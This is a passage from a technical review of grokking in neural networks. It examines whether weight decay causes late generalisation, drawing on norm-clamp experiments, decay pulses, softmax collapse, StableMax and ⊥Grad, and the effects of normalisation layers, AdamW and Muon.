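Keeping the norm down can also help when another part of the training objective pushes it up. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) added a contrastive loss, which pulls together the representations of examples with the same answer but also inflates the norm. When the norm was also clamped at a low value, the networks generalised a median of 8.6 times sooner than the baseline.

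### What the clamp does to weight decay

It may seem that the clamp tests the norm while leaving decay as it was. In fact, it almost removes λ from the training rule. Let u be the step that AdamW takes before decay. The update gives (1 − ηλ)θ + u, and the clamp rescales the result to a fixed length. Only the direction survives, and that is the direction of

θ + u/(1 − ηλ)

With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, decay therefore does no more than lengthen u by 0.1%.

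The weights still shrink, though. After a network has fitted its data, the cross-entropy loss keeps pushing its norm up, and the clamp cancels this by shrinking every weight by the same fraction, which is exactly what weight decay does. Under gradient flow on a sphere, the strength of this substitute decay is

λ_clamp = −θ·∇L / ‖θ‖²

For a ReLU network without biases that fits each example with a margin of about m, the numerator is roughly proportional to m·e^(−m). A larger norm means larger margins, so the substitute decay becomes much weaker. That would explain why the delay grows steeply with the held norm. AdamW rescales the gradients, so the formula can't predict the exponent of 7.5, but it suggests that holding the norm high is similar to weakening the decay.

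Truong and colleagues agree about low norms, where their clamped runs match free runs with stronger decay. For high norms, they argue that no decay setting could reproduce the delay, because decay can only lower the norm. But their comparison covered only λ from 1 to 8, and their free run at λ = 0.3 generalised at a norm of about 63, the same as the clamp at ρ = 1.15.

### Learning rate or output scale?

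Clamping the norm also changes the effective learning rate, which is the size of an update relative to the size of the weights. At the same learning rate η, a larger norm makes the effective learning rate smaller. Lyle and colleagues argued that the effective learning rate drives generalisation, rather than the norm itself.

The table above is evidence against the effective learning rate as the main explanation. Raising ρ from 0.85 to 1.30 at η = 0.001 reduces the relative step by about a third but lengthens the delay almost 19-fold. Then raising η to 0.008 more than makes up for the smaller relative step, but the delay is still 11 times as long as at ρ = 0.85 and η = 0.001. This assumes that AdamW's steps grow in proportion to η, which is only approximately true. The learning rate does matter, since an eightfold increase shortened the delay by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2.

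The size of the network's outputs is a better explanation for the delay. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, also clamped the weight norm, but divided the output scores by a fixed "temperature" τ before computing the loss. Because τ is not a weight, it changes the scores without changing the norm. For addition modulo 59, raising the clamped norm by 15% increased the time to generalise from 3,675 steps to 12,600. With the norm still 15% higher, setting τ to 1.7 reduced the time to 3,450 steps. The time to fit the training data hardly changed.

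Using τ to return the scores to their original scale removed 83% of the added delay for modulus 59 and 89% for modulus 97. Most of the norm's effect therefore comes from larger scores, which bring the predicted probabilities on the training examples close to 1 and leave very little gradient. This fits the idea that the clamp acts as a substitute for weight decay that weakens as the margins grow.

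With squared error, where the correct answers fix the scale of the outputs, a 15% higher norm still made training take 1.7 to 1.9 times as long. Truong could not explain this slowdown. So the norm affects training time under both losses, but probably for different reasons.

Truong also checked whether constant rescaling, rather than the norm it maintains, causes the delay. Truong clamped one copy of a partly trained network at its current norm and another at a norm 15% higher. The first generalised after another 7,200 steps and the second after about 24,200. Both copies underwent the same operation, so the difference must come from the norm at which each was held.

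A check with higher-precision arithmetic weakens the claim that networks generalise at any norm. At ρ = 1.25, networks generalised after about 25,000 steps in 32-bit arithmetic but had not generalised after 60,000 steps in 64-bit arithmetic, apparently because rounding errors had helped the 32-bit runs. The 32-bit and 64-bit results agreed at ρ = 1.15, so the exponential law is reliable up to about that value.

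### Short pulses of decay

In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) made a much smaller change than a clamp, which alters the whole run. They saved the full state of a network at many points between fitting and generalising, restarted training from each, and raised or lowered λ for 500 epochs before returning λ to its original value. The study covers 70 original runs on three tasks and 239,260 restarted branches.

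The main task is to say whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity. The normal decay strength is 5, and the pulses raise or lower it by at most 0.25. The strongest positive pulse adds only as much decay as 25 ordinary epochs.

In one typical run, the network fitted its training data by epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy around epoch 9,600. Pulses of higher or lower weight decay before about epoch 5,000 shifted the time of generalisation unpredictably. Starting around epoch 5,000 to 5,500, when test accuracy was still at chance, larger increases in decay reliably brought generalisation forward by more, and larger decreases delayed it by more. In the other two tasks, sparse parity and modular addition, the effects of pulses also became predictable before test accuracy began to rise.

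Because each group of branches starts from an identical state and differs only in λ, this is the cleanest evidence that decay affects timing. Lin and Wang also tested whether the pulses changed which solution the network reached. They measured the test loss along a straight line between the weights of each branch and those of the original run, each taken at the moment it generalised. After early pulses in the main task, a high loss barrier often separated the two solutions. After late pulses the barrier almost disappeared, but the ordered effect on timing remained. By then decay mostly affected when the network generalised and had little influence on which solution it reached.

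The total norm can't explain this change. In the main task, it stayed within about 4% of its value when the network fit the training data for most of the plateau, and its small changes barely correlated with the growth of the ordered response. In the other two tasks, the norm fell more clearly before generalisation.

Because their norm stayed constant, these networks also do not fit the simplest account of the slow phase. Lin and Wang used η = 0.001, so at λ = 5 a weight with no loss gradient halves about every 140 epochs and would be negligible after 1,000 epochs, yet the plateau lasted about 9,000. The loss gradient must have been replacing weight about as fast as decay removed it, and Lin and Wang suggest that the networks generalised when this balance shifted.

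On the main task, however, only 177 of 1,000 networks reached 95% test accuracy by the end of training. The researchers kept the 105 with a long plateau and a sharp rise, and analysed the first 30. For sparse parity, they kept 24 of 508. The modular-addition runs needed no selection and gave particularly consistent results, so selection alone can't have produced the pattern.

### Which weights remain

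A small norm is not enough to make a network generalise early. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, trained a network on addition modulo 67 until it generalised, then kept only the largest 40% of its weights. They reset these to their initial values and trained the smaller network again. It generalised almost as soon as it fitted the training data. Full networks scaled down to the same initial norm took much longer, as did equally sparse networks produced by other pruning methods.

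The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the choice of weights came from a network that had already solved the task and so carried information about the solution. When Minegishi and colleagues chose the weights before the original network had generalised, the smaller network did not fully generalise. They also matched only the initial norm, and Truong and colleagues later found that a single change in norm soon wears off. The experiment therefore rules out a small initial norm as the reason for the speed-up but does not test a norm that stays small.

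In a second experiment, Minegishi and colleagues took a network that had memorised its training data and trained it only to choose which weights to switch off, leaving the others unchanged. Test accuracy rose to 92% in 2,000 epochs. Ordinary training with weight decay reached 100%, and combining the two was fastest at first. Switching weights off also lowers the norm, so this experiment doesn't separate the effects of structure and size either. But it shows that a network can get most of the way to a general solution by removing the right weights, without gradually shrinking any.

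*A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) found something similar on a parity task. As the network generalised, a small group of neurons grew in norm and took over from the other neurons in determining its predictions. One part of a network can therefore grow while another decays, and the total norm shows only the net change.

### Outcome, timing and the total norm

Much of the apparent conflict comes from treating the total norm as a measure of what decay has done. The squared norm has two parts:

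‖θ‖² = ‖Pθ‖² + ‖(I − P)θ‖²

Suppose the part of the weights that the training data do not constrain falls from 36 to 4, while the part that determines the training outputs grows from 64 to 96. The total stays at 100, although decay has removed most of the unconstrained part. If the second part grows by more than 32, the total rises. A network can therefore generalise while its norm stays constant or rises, even if decay causes the generalisation.

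This would also reconcile the clamp with the results of Sager and colleagues. Fixing the total norm does not stop weight from moving out of the unconstrained directions, so networks can still generalise. A higher total norm delays generalisation mainly because, under cross-entropy, it makes the outputs larger and the remaining gradient weaker.

Weight decay can affect both whether a network generalises and when it does. The best evidence that it can determine whether a network generalises is the sweep in which no run generalised without decay and all 20 runs did at four moderate strengths. Weight decay caused generalisation in that experiment. The effect was weaker in Ootani's runs, where decay raised the chance of success from 20% to 90%. The pulses show that even a small, temporary change in decay can bring generalisation forward or delay it once training has reached the later part of the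 plateau.

The effect is better established than its explanation in terms of unconstrained weights. Sager and colleagues changed those weights only indirectly, by altering the learning signal, and Lin and Wang tracked only the total norm. A direct test would hold the norm of the unconstrained weights at different values, leave the other weights free, and check whether the delay changes with that norm.

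## Can late generalisation happen without weight decay?

The sweeps over λ show that weight decay caused generalisation in some networks, but others may generalise without it. When λ = 0 and each step uses the whole training set, only the loss gradient moves the weights. Any late change must therefore come from the gradient that remains after the network has fitted its training data.

A very small gradient can be enough. Under gradient flow the training loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the distance that the weights travel in a time T is at most

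√(T × fall in training loss)

The training loss must fall by at least 0.0001 for the weights to move a distance of 1 in 10,000 units of time. On most plots, a fall from 0.0001 to zero looks like a flat line.

The two-weight model ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ can generalise late without weight decay. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁, and the training examples are x = (1, 0) with answer 1 and x = (0, 0.01) with answer 0. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors and η = 0.1, each step multiplies w₂ by 0.99999. If w₂ starts at 1, the training loss after 100 steps is about 0.00005, but the squared error on a new example with x₂ = 1 is still almost 1. Reducing w₂ a hundredfold takes about 460,000 steps, exactly as many as weight decay with λ = 0.0001 would take to shrink a weight that receives no gradient by the same factor.

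Boursier and colleagues remark that, to the best of their knowledge, late generalisation can't occur in regression without weight decay, although it can in classification. This is a comment on the literature and not part of their two-phase theorem. The example above contradicts the remark if a loss of 0.00005 counts as fitted. Several less artificial examples also contradict it.

### Networks trained on squared error

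Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, trained a two-layer network on 49% of the pairs in a modular arithmetic task, using plain gradient descent on the squared error with no regularisation. The network squares its hidden values. Training accuracy reached 100% long before test accuracy rose. The norms of the weight matrices started to grow when generalisation began, so a falling norm can't explain the result.

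Gromov also wrote down weights that solve modular addition, and gradient descent found nearly the same ones. For inputs a and b, a hidden neuron with frequency w computes

(cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂))²

Expanding the square gives the term in a + b needed for the task, along with other terms such as one in a − b. The neuron's output weight for answer c is cos(wc + φ₃). If φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂ in every neuron and the phases are otherwise random, the a + b terms add up across neurons and the others nearly cancel.

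The training loss could still fall after the network reached perfect training accuracy. Accuracy only requires the correct answer to have the highest output, whereas the squared error reaches zero only when that output equals 1 and all the others equal 0. The loss fell slowly during the plateau, then slightly faster as the periodic features formed. Gromov suggests that, from some point on, learning the right features is the only way to reduce the training loss. Regularisation and adaptive optimisers generally shortened the delay and reduced the amount of data needed.

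Kumar and colleagues' main example is a regression task. The inputs have D random coordinates, and the target is half the square of one weighted sum of them. The network has one hidden layer, and its initial features represent linear functions much more strongly than quadratic ones. It therefore starts by fitting the training data largely with a linear function, which is useless for this target, and the test error rises. Later the hidden weights align with the direction that defines the weighted sum, the linear part cancels out, and the test error falls.

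A kernel method with the initial features would need on the order of D² examples, while a network that changes its features needs only about D. The delay appears when the training set is between these two sizes. In one comparison, 50 examples were too few, 120 led to late generalisation, and 500 removed the delay. Kumar and colleagues also controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. A large α makes training lazier and lengthens the delay, while a small α removes the delay.

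This constant and weight decay have opposite effects on the delay. In one series of runs, raising λ from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising α from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back. Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay ends lazy training sooner because it shrinks all weights regardless of the data, which forces the features to change. In a transformer trained with AdamW, however, the network departed from its linear approximation early and still generalised late. They therefore accept that something other than the transition from lazy to rich training could cause a delay.

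These examples also rely on shallow networks. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in the unregularised squared-error settings where shallow networks do.

### A weak signal among noise features

Gning and Dohmatob, in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, built a model simple enough to solve. Each input contains one core feature, εy, where y = ±1 is the correct label and ε is small. It also contains d noise features, a random vector z that has nothing to do with the label. The model is

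f = uv·(εy) + w·z

and trains on n examples with squared error. The core coefficient θ = εuv is the core feature's contribution to the correct answer, and it equals 1 when that feature does all the work. Test accuracy depends only on the ratio θ/‖w‖.

Take n = 400, d = 360 and ε = 0.01, one of the settings in their experiments. The noise features can't fit all the labels, but by chance they can account for about d/n, or 90%, of the variation. Training accuracy soon reaches about 99.9% while test accuracy stays close to 50%. Only the remaining error still drives the core coefficient, which obeys approximately

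dθ/dt = 2ε(1 − d/n)·θ(1 − θ) − 2λθ

Without weight decay, θ climbs slowly to 1 on a time scale of 1/(2ε(1 − d/n)), which is 500 here. As it climbs, less of the target is left for the noise features to fit, so their weights shrink. The weak signal causes the delay, so late generalisation can happen even when λ is zero.

If θ starts at 0.01, the formulas in the paper give the following values:

| λ | Time to reach 95% test accuracy | Final test accuracy |
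|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,100 | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 3,900 | 99.9% |
| 0.00015 | 4,800 | 97% |
| 0.0002 | Never | 91% |
| 0.001 | Never | 50% |

Here weight decay lengthens the delay and then prevents success altogether. This matches the experiments at this signal strength, where the model reached the 95% target without decay but not with λ = 0.001. The reason is that the general solution in this task needs much larger weights than the memorised one. Relying fully on the core feature requires uv = 100, so u² + v² must be at least 200, whereas the model can reach 99.9% training accuracy using the noise features with a squared norm of about 9.

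### What counts as fitted

With 360 noise features, a tenth of the squared error remains during the plateau, so the model has arguably not fitted its data. With 395, only about 1% remains, and the model still generalises late without decay. But if there are more noise features than examples, they fit the labels exactly, so the gradient vanishes and the core coefficient stops growing. Weight decay doesn't help in this case, because it shrinks the weak core coefficient to zero and leaves test accuracy at chance.

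The remark by Boursier and colleagues therefore holds at exactly zero training loss, where plain gradient descent stops, but not for networks that fit their data almost exactly or only classify every example correctly. Most experiments on late generalisation require only one of these looser fits. In the experiments of Gromov and of Kumar and colleagues, the training loss was still positive and falling, and Kumar and colleagues call the early fit imperfect.

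The training loss can help distinguish the mechanisms. Under gradient flow without decay, the training loss must fall as long as the weights are moving, whereas with decay the weights can move while the training loss stays flat or rises slightly.

### Larger weights and larger margins

Cross-entropy never reaches zero at finite weights, so in exact arithmetic some gradient always remains. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, worked out where that gradient leads. For a homogeneous network, whose outputs scale as the L-th power of the weights, let m be the smallest margin on any training example. The normalised margin is

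m / ‖θ‖^L

Once the training loss is low enough, the weight norm grows without limit and a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. The direction of the weights approaches a stationary point of the margin-maximisation problem.

This favours functions that can be represented with a small weight norm, even though the weights grow. A network with L layers and margin m would need a weight norm of ‖θ‖/m^(1/L) to produce a margin of 1 with its weights in the same direction. Suppose the norm of a two-layer network grows from 10 to 20 while its margin grows from 5 to 40. The norm it needs for a margin of 1 falls from 4.5 to 3.2. The network has moved towards a function that needs a smaller norm, but someone looking only at a plot of its actual weight norm would conclude the opposite.

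Without weight decay, the margin grows slowly. With one weight w and the loss e^(−w), gradient flow starting at w = 0 gives w = ln(1 + t). The margin, which here equals w, reaches 10 after about 22,000 units of time and 20 after about 485 million. Boursier and colleagues cite Lyu and colleagues as showing that the late transition tends to come much later, and less sharply, without weight decay.

### Rounding errors that stop training

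On a real computer this slow process can stop completely. To compute the cross-entropy loss, a program first turns the scores z into probabilities with the softmax function, which for the correct answer y is

e^(z_y) / (sum of e^(z_k) over all answers k)

In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than 2⁻²³, or about one ten-millionth, to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. If the correct score, z_y, exceeds every other score by more than about 16, the sum in the denominator equals e^(z_y). The loss and the gradient through the correct score are then exactly zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. The wrong answers still receive tiny gradients, but these are not enough for the network to generalise. When the researchers set the gradient for the correct answer to zero, generalisation stopped in a very similar way.

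Cross-entropy itself pushes networks towards collapse. After the networks fitted their data, the updates pointed largely in the direction of the existing weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layer. Such updates raise the scores and lower the loss without changing any prediction.

Prieto and colleagues trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, without weight decay. With enough training data, test accuracy rose until collapse set in. Using 64-bit arithmetic in the softmax delayed the collapse and let test accuracy rise further, while 16-bit arithmetic had the opposite effect. When the networks trained on only 40% of the number pairs, collapse came before test accuracy improved.

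Their first remedy, StableMax, replaces e^x in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 for x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) for x < 0

With this change, the same type of network generalised late on 40% of the pairs without any regularisation, and it also learned sparse parity. The weight norm rose substantially throughout. This is the clearest evidence that deeper networks trained as classifiers do not need weight decay to generalise late either.

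Rounding may not have been the whole problem, because StableMax also changes the loss. If the correct answer scores 10 and a single wrong answer scores −10, softmax gives the wrong answer a probability of about two in a billion, while StableMax gives it 0.8%. StableMax therefore leaves a far larger gradient, which would speed up late training even without rounding. Changing only the numerical precision is a cleaner test, and a network trained on 40% of the pairs failed to generalise even with a 64-bit softmax. Prieto and colleagues conclude that higher precision only postpones the collapse, but the softmax gradient may also be too small for the network to generalise in a reasonable time.

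Singh and colleagues also used StableMax, and found that weight decay can still matter. They trained transformers on 30% of the tables for modular addition and subtraction. Networks that learned only from the correct answers did not generalise within 15,000 iterations with Adam and no decay, but did with AdamW and λ = 1. The only networks that generalised without decay were students of the teacher network described earlier.

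### An optimiser that removes the growth

The other remedy of Prieto and colleagues, an optimiser called ⊥Grad, deletes the part of the gradient that points along the weights:

θ ← θ − η[∇L − (θ·∇L/‖θ‖²)θ]

A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first memorising the training set. Prieto and colleagues present this as generalisation without weight decay. But collecting terms gives

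θ ← θ − η∇L − ηλθ, with λ = −θ·∇L/‖θ‖²

so ⊥Grad is weight decay with a strength that adjusts itself at every step. When the loss pushes the norm up, this λ is positive, and it is the same substitute decay that a norm clamp applies. The success of ⊥Grad is therefore evidence that shrinking the weights helps.

Prieto and colleagues argue that weight decay mainly prevents rounding errors and stops the useless growth of the scores. Decay shrinks the weights along the same direction in which cross-entropy enlarges them. At first the loss falls faster than the penalty rises, so the scores still grow. Generalisation starts once further growth no longer lowers the loss by more than it raises the penalty, which would explain why it comes late with weight decay but early with ⊥Grad. They leave open whether decay also acts through the effective learning rate.

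If this explanation is right, weight decay seemed necessary partly because many runs without it stopped learning for a numerical reason. A network trained at λ = 0 with cross-entropy and 32-bit arithmetic may fail only because its gradient fell to zero, so the failure doesn't show that the network had no tendency toward small weights.

This can't fully explain what decay does, because weight decay also produces late generalisation in matrix completion and ridge regression, which use squared error and have no softmax to collapse. Rounding errors don't always hurt, either. In Truong's experiments with a clamped norm, they apparently helped some 32-bit runs to generalise.

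The best-known run in the founding paper used Adam without decay on half of a division table. Prieto and colleagues point out that networks can generalise without regularisation when the training set is large enough, which may be why that run succeeded. They also suspect that "slingshots" played a role. These are sudden spikes in the training loss that can occur with Adam and may keep a network from collapsing completely. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) cites earlier observations that generalisation accompanies such instability and rapid growth in the norm. Nobody has established which of these mechanisms moved the weights in the original run.

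### Other penalties with the same delay

Other explicit penalties can also replace weight decay. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Tikeng Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) added small ℓ1 or nuclear-norm penalties to the loss. They proved that, under a condition on the loss near the initial weights, training first fits the data and then takes on the order of 1/(ημ) further steps to minimise the penalty, where η is the learning rate and μ is the penalty's strength. Weight decay has the same scaling.

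In one experiment, a linear model was trained to recover 100 coefficients, only five of them non-zero, from 30 measurements, with a learning rate of η = 0.1 and an ℓ1 penalty of μ = 0.00001. The training error fell to about 0.000001 long before the coefficients were right. The delay occurred because the ℓ1 penalty moves a coefficient that receives no opposing gradient by only ημ per step, so removing a wrong coefficient of 0.1 takes 100,000 steps. A nuclear-norm penalty produced a similar delay when a model was trained to complete a 10-by-10 matrix of rank two from 70 of its entries.

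Ordinary weight decay fails on both tasks when the model has a single layer. It leads to the smallest-norm fit, which misses any part of the true coefficients that lies outside the span of the training inputs. With 30 random measurements of 100 coefficients, that part makes up 70% of their squared length on average. If the initial weights are large, the test error still drops abruptly late in training as decay removes them, but the error levels off far from zero. Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues call this "grokking without understanding".

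The failure depends on the architecture as well as the penalty. If each coefficient were a product of two weights, or the matrix a product of two matrices, weight decay on those factors would act as the ℓ1 or nuclear-norm penalty, respectively. Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues also found that adding depth can produce or remove late generalisation without any explicit penalty, because gradient descent in deep linear networks already tends towards sparse or low-rank solutions. These results extend the hypothesis about weight decay more than they contradict it. Late generalisation depends on a bias towards certain end-to-end functions, and weight decay is one of several possible sources of that bias.

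They also trained a fully connected network on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 97. It generalised late with an ℓ1, nuclear-norm or ordinary squared penalty, and weaker penalties delayed generalisation further. With the ℓ1 penalty, the ordinary weight norm increased even as the network generalised. Nanda and colleagues' transformers never generalised with an ℓ1 penalty, so it can't replace weight decay in every architecture or at every strength.

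### Necessary, sufficient or one of several pressures

Late generalisation can happen without weight decay, as it does in shallow networks trained on squared error and in deeper classifiers trained with StableMax. Weight decay also doesn't guarantee generalisation. It can't recover sparse coefficients in a single-layer model, and in Gning and Dohmatob's model it removes the feature that generalises.

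A weaker version of the hypothesis is still tenable. A network can generalise late if, after it has fitted the training data, some weak pressure keeps acting on its weights and favours a function that generalises. This pressure can come from weight decay, the small squared error that remains after fitting, the slow growth of the normalised margin, or explicit penalties that encourage sparsity or low rank.

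Unlike pressures that come from the loss, weight decay still acts when the training loss is exactly zero, and it doesn't weaken as the fit improves. That would explain why Prieto and colleagues judge it the most reliable way to produce late generalisation. A comparison with λ = 0 can therefore mislead if the run without decay is too short or has stalled because of rounding. A fair comparison would report the training loss on a logarithmic scale and repeat the λ = 0 run in higher precision.

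## How do normalisation layers and adaptive optimisers alter the pressure?

The argument that weight decay simplifies a network depends on each function requiring a definite minimum weight norm. This is only partly true in most modern networks, because normalisation layers make the output independent of the scale of many weights. These networks are also usually trained with optimisers such as AdamW, whose decoupled decay does not minimise the squared norm.

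### Weights whose size cancels

A normalisation layer subtracts the mean from a set of activations z and divides by their standard deviation:

norm(z) = γ · (z − mean)/(standard deviation) + β

Layer normalisation computes the mean and standard deviation over all the units in a layer for one example at a time, while batch normalisation computes them for one unit over a batch of examples. The network learns the gain γ and the shift β.

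If a layer normalises z = Wx, multiplying W by a positive number c also multiplies the mean and standard deviation of z by c, so the layer's output stays the same and the loss satisfies L(cW) = L(W). Such weights are called scale-invariant. Van Laarhoven (2017) pointed out in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* that the penalty on them can shrink towards zero without changing the function the network computes. They therefore add almost nothing to the representation cost of any function, and penalising them cannot favour one function over another.

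Differentiating L(cW) = L(W) with respect to c, at c = 1, gives W·∇L(W) = 0, so the gradient is at right angles to the weights. Differentiating with respect to W gives ∇L(cW) = ∇L(W)/c, so scaling up the weights shrinks the gradient by the same factor.

The loss L(w) = 1 − w₁/‖w‖ depends only on the direction of w. Its gradient is (−1, 0) at w = (0, 1) and (−0.1, 0) at w = (0, 10). With a learning rate of η = 0.1, one step of gradient descent turns the short vector by 5.7 degrees and the long one by 0.057 degrees, so weights ten times larger turn a hundred times more slowly. The effective learning rate of gradient descent is therefore η/‖w‖². For Adam it is η/‖w‖, because the length of Adam's step hardly depends on the size of the gradient.

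### Decay as an accelerator

A step at right angles to the weights always makes them longer, by Pythagoras' theorem, while decay makes them shorter. If g is the gradient, the two effects balance when

‖w‖² = (1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²‖g‖²

For small ηλ, the weights then turn by about √(2ηλ) radians per step. The table assumes η = 0.1, a starting norm of 1 and a random gradient of length 1/‖w‖:

| λ | Norm after a million steps | Turn per step |
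|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.9 | 0.04° |
| 0.0001 | 4.7 | 0.26° |
| 0.0016 | 2.4 | 1.0° |

Without weight decay, the weights keep growing and their direction changes more and more slowly. In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, Defazio (2025) checked the predicted balance by measuring the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm in an image classifier with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001. The ratio started at a different value in each normalised layer but soon converged to the predicted value in all of them.

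Several experiments suggest that weight decay affects normalised networks mostly through the effective learning rate. When van Laarhoven rescaled the weights of an image classifier to length 1 after every step, the decay coefficient λ had almost no effect on test error, except at large values. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) concluded from image classification experiments that the effective learning rate explains nearly all of the benefit of decay in networks with batch normalisation.

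Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi derived a similar balance for AdamW in *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023), in which the weights' rotation per step depends on the product ηλ and their norm depends on the ratio η/λ. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), Wen, Dang and colleagues compared two 1.2-billion-parameter language models with the same ηλ, one with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.2 and the other with η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1. Their training losses were almost identical, but the norms of the measured key and query matrices were about twice as large in the second model.

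These balances rely on noise from random batches, while many experiments on late generalisation use the full training set at every step. In that case, gradient flow gives a simpler result. Let r be the norm of a scale-invariant layer and u its direction:

dr/dt = −λr

du/dt = −∇L(u)/r²

Decay does not appear in the second equation, so it affects the direction only through r. If every layer is scale-invariant, all the norms shrink by the same factor, and the network follows the same path of functions as it would without decay, but e^(2λt) times faster. After a time of 3/λ it has gone as far as an undecayed network would in about 200/λ. (With finite steps this eventually fails, because the effective learning rate becomes too large.)

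A fully normalised network could therefore generalise after a delay of roughly 1/λ even though decay doesn't push it towards simple functions. The slow drift that Boursier and colleagues derived would move the weights directly towards the origin and leave the function unchanged. So a delay that scales with 1/λ isn't by itself evidence that decay is simplifying the function.

### Where size still matters in a transformer

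Transformers are only partly scale-invariant. Each attention layer and each MLP (the block of hidden neurons that follows attention) adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, and the next block usually works on a normalised copy of that sum. Doubling one block's output weights changes the network's function because it gives that block more influence relative to the others. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) reports that in transformers of this kind, such as Llama 3, the part of the update at right angles to the weights adds little to their norm, whereas in the simple theory it supplies all of the norm's growth.

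The unembedding turns the final activations into scores. It comes after the last normalisation, so its norm sets the scale of the scores. Truong and colleagues, who ran the clamp experiment, measured norms at the moment of generalisation in a one-layer transformer with layer normalisation. The total norm varied by 15 to 17% across training set sizes, but the unembedding norm by only 3 to 5%. Holding the unembedding norm above its usual value at most doubled the delay before generalisation, a much weaker effect than clamping the total norm had in networks without normalisation.

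Weight decay on the unembedding can still simplify the layers before it. In Musat's derivation, this decay creates a pressure towards similar activations for examples with the same answer. That pressure remains when normalisation fixes the length of the activations.

The product of the query and key matrices determines how sharply attention concentrates on particular positions. The standard design has no normalisation between these two matrices, so applying weight decay to both still acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on their product. Some models, including those of Wen and colleagues, normalise the queries and keys themselves. This cancels the effect of the product's size, so the argument that weight decay favours a low-rank product no longer applies.

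The gains γ in a normalisation layer can let the network offset weight decay. A matrix W that follows the layer acts on γ times the normalised input, so multiplying W by c and dividing γ by c leaves the output unchanged. If training decays W but not γ, as is common, γ can grow to compensate as W shrinks. If it decays both, the identity for two numbers applies to each input coordinate, and the penalty on W and γ becomes a penalty on their product, which can remove whole coordinates.

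### AdamW and the largest weight

AdamW divides each weight's average gradient by its typical size, which we can call σᵢ, before taking a step. If σᵢ were constant, the gradient and the decay would balance where

∇ᵢL = −λσᵢθᵢ

This is the condition for a stationary point of L + (λ/2)Σσᵢθᵢ². Decoupled decay then acts like a squared penalty with a separate strength for each weight.

Suppose the model ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has a single training example, x = (3, 1), with answer 4. Gradient descent with a very small decay ends near (1.2, 0.4), the fit with the smallest sum of squares. The gradient for w₁ is always three times the gradient for w₂, but AdamW divides out that factor and moves both weights equally. Only decay changes w₁ − w₂, and it shrinks this difference towards zero, so the weights drift to (1, 1), the fit that keeps the largest weight as small as possible.

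So the slow phase can still happen under AdamW, but it may lead to a different solution. This also gives some support to Mohamadi and colleagues' decision to measure networks by their largest weight.

In full-batch training, σᵢ falls as the gradient falls, so the penalty on anything the data require fades away. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved what remains of it. If full-batch AdamW converges, it reaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the original loss under the constraint

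max |θᵢ| ≤ 1/λ

The limit on a weight's size is 1/λ because the gradient part of an AdamW step moves a weight by at most about η, while decay moves it by ηλ|θᵢ|, which is larger once |θᵢ| exceeds 1/λ. The theorem requires a learning rate that never rises but whose sum over all steps is infinite. It also requires AdamW to average squared gradients over at least as long a period as it averages gradients, which it does under the usual settings. For a convex loss, the end point has the lowest loss of any point within the limit.

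This constraint does not penalise weights within the limit. For a product uv with a target of 0.2 and λ = 0.3, gradient descent with decay shrinks the product to zero, as in the worked example for matrices. Under AdamW without noise, a product that starts from small positive factors grows to 0.2 and stays there. The step-by-step removal of small singular values, on which the low-rank argument depends, therefore does not occur here.

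Noise from random batches keeps σᵢ well above zero, so the squared penalty persists. If σᵢ is similar across both factors, the penalty again acts roughly like a nuclear-norm penalty, which may be why the rank fell in Kobayashi and colleagues' transformer. Noise also tends to keep the weights well within Xie and Li's limit. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, that limit is 10, while the balance that Kosson and colleagues derived gives a typical weight of about 0.07.

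### Muon and the largest singular value

Many developers have adopted Muon, a newer optimiser, in place of AdamW since 2025. At every step, Muon takes the running sum of gradients for each weight matrix and replaces all of that sum's non-zero singular values with 1. The step can therefore add at most η to the largest singular value of the weights, while decay removes ηλ times that value.

Chen, Li and Liu (2025) showed in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* that Muon with decoupled decay minimises the loss subject to a limit of 1/λ on the largest singular value (the spectral norm) of a weight matrix. As with AdamW, the guarantee for a general loss covers only the first-order conditions. If a matrix starts above the limit, each step multiplies the excess by at most 1 − ηλ.

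Limiting the largest singular value does nearly the opposite of favouring low rank. The target in the earlier example had singular values of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. At λ = 0.3 the limit is 3.3, so Muon would keep all five unchanged. At λ = 2 the limit is 0.5, and the best matrix within that limit has singular values 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Its rank is still five, and its effective rank is 4.8, compared with 4.4 for the target.

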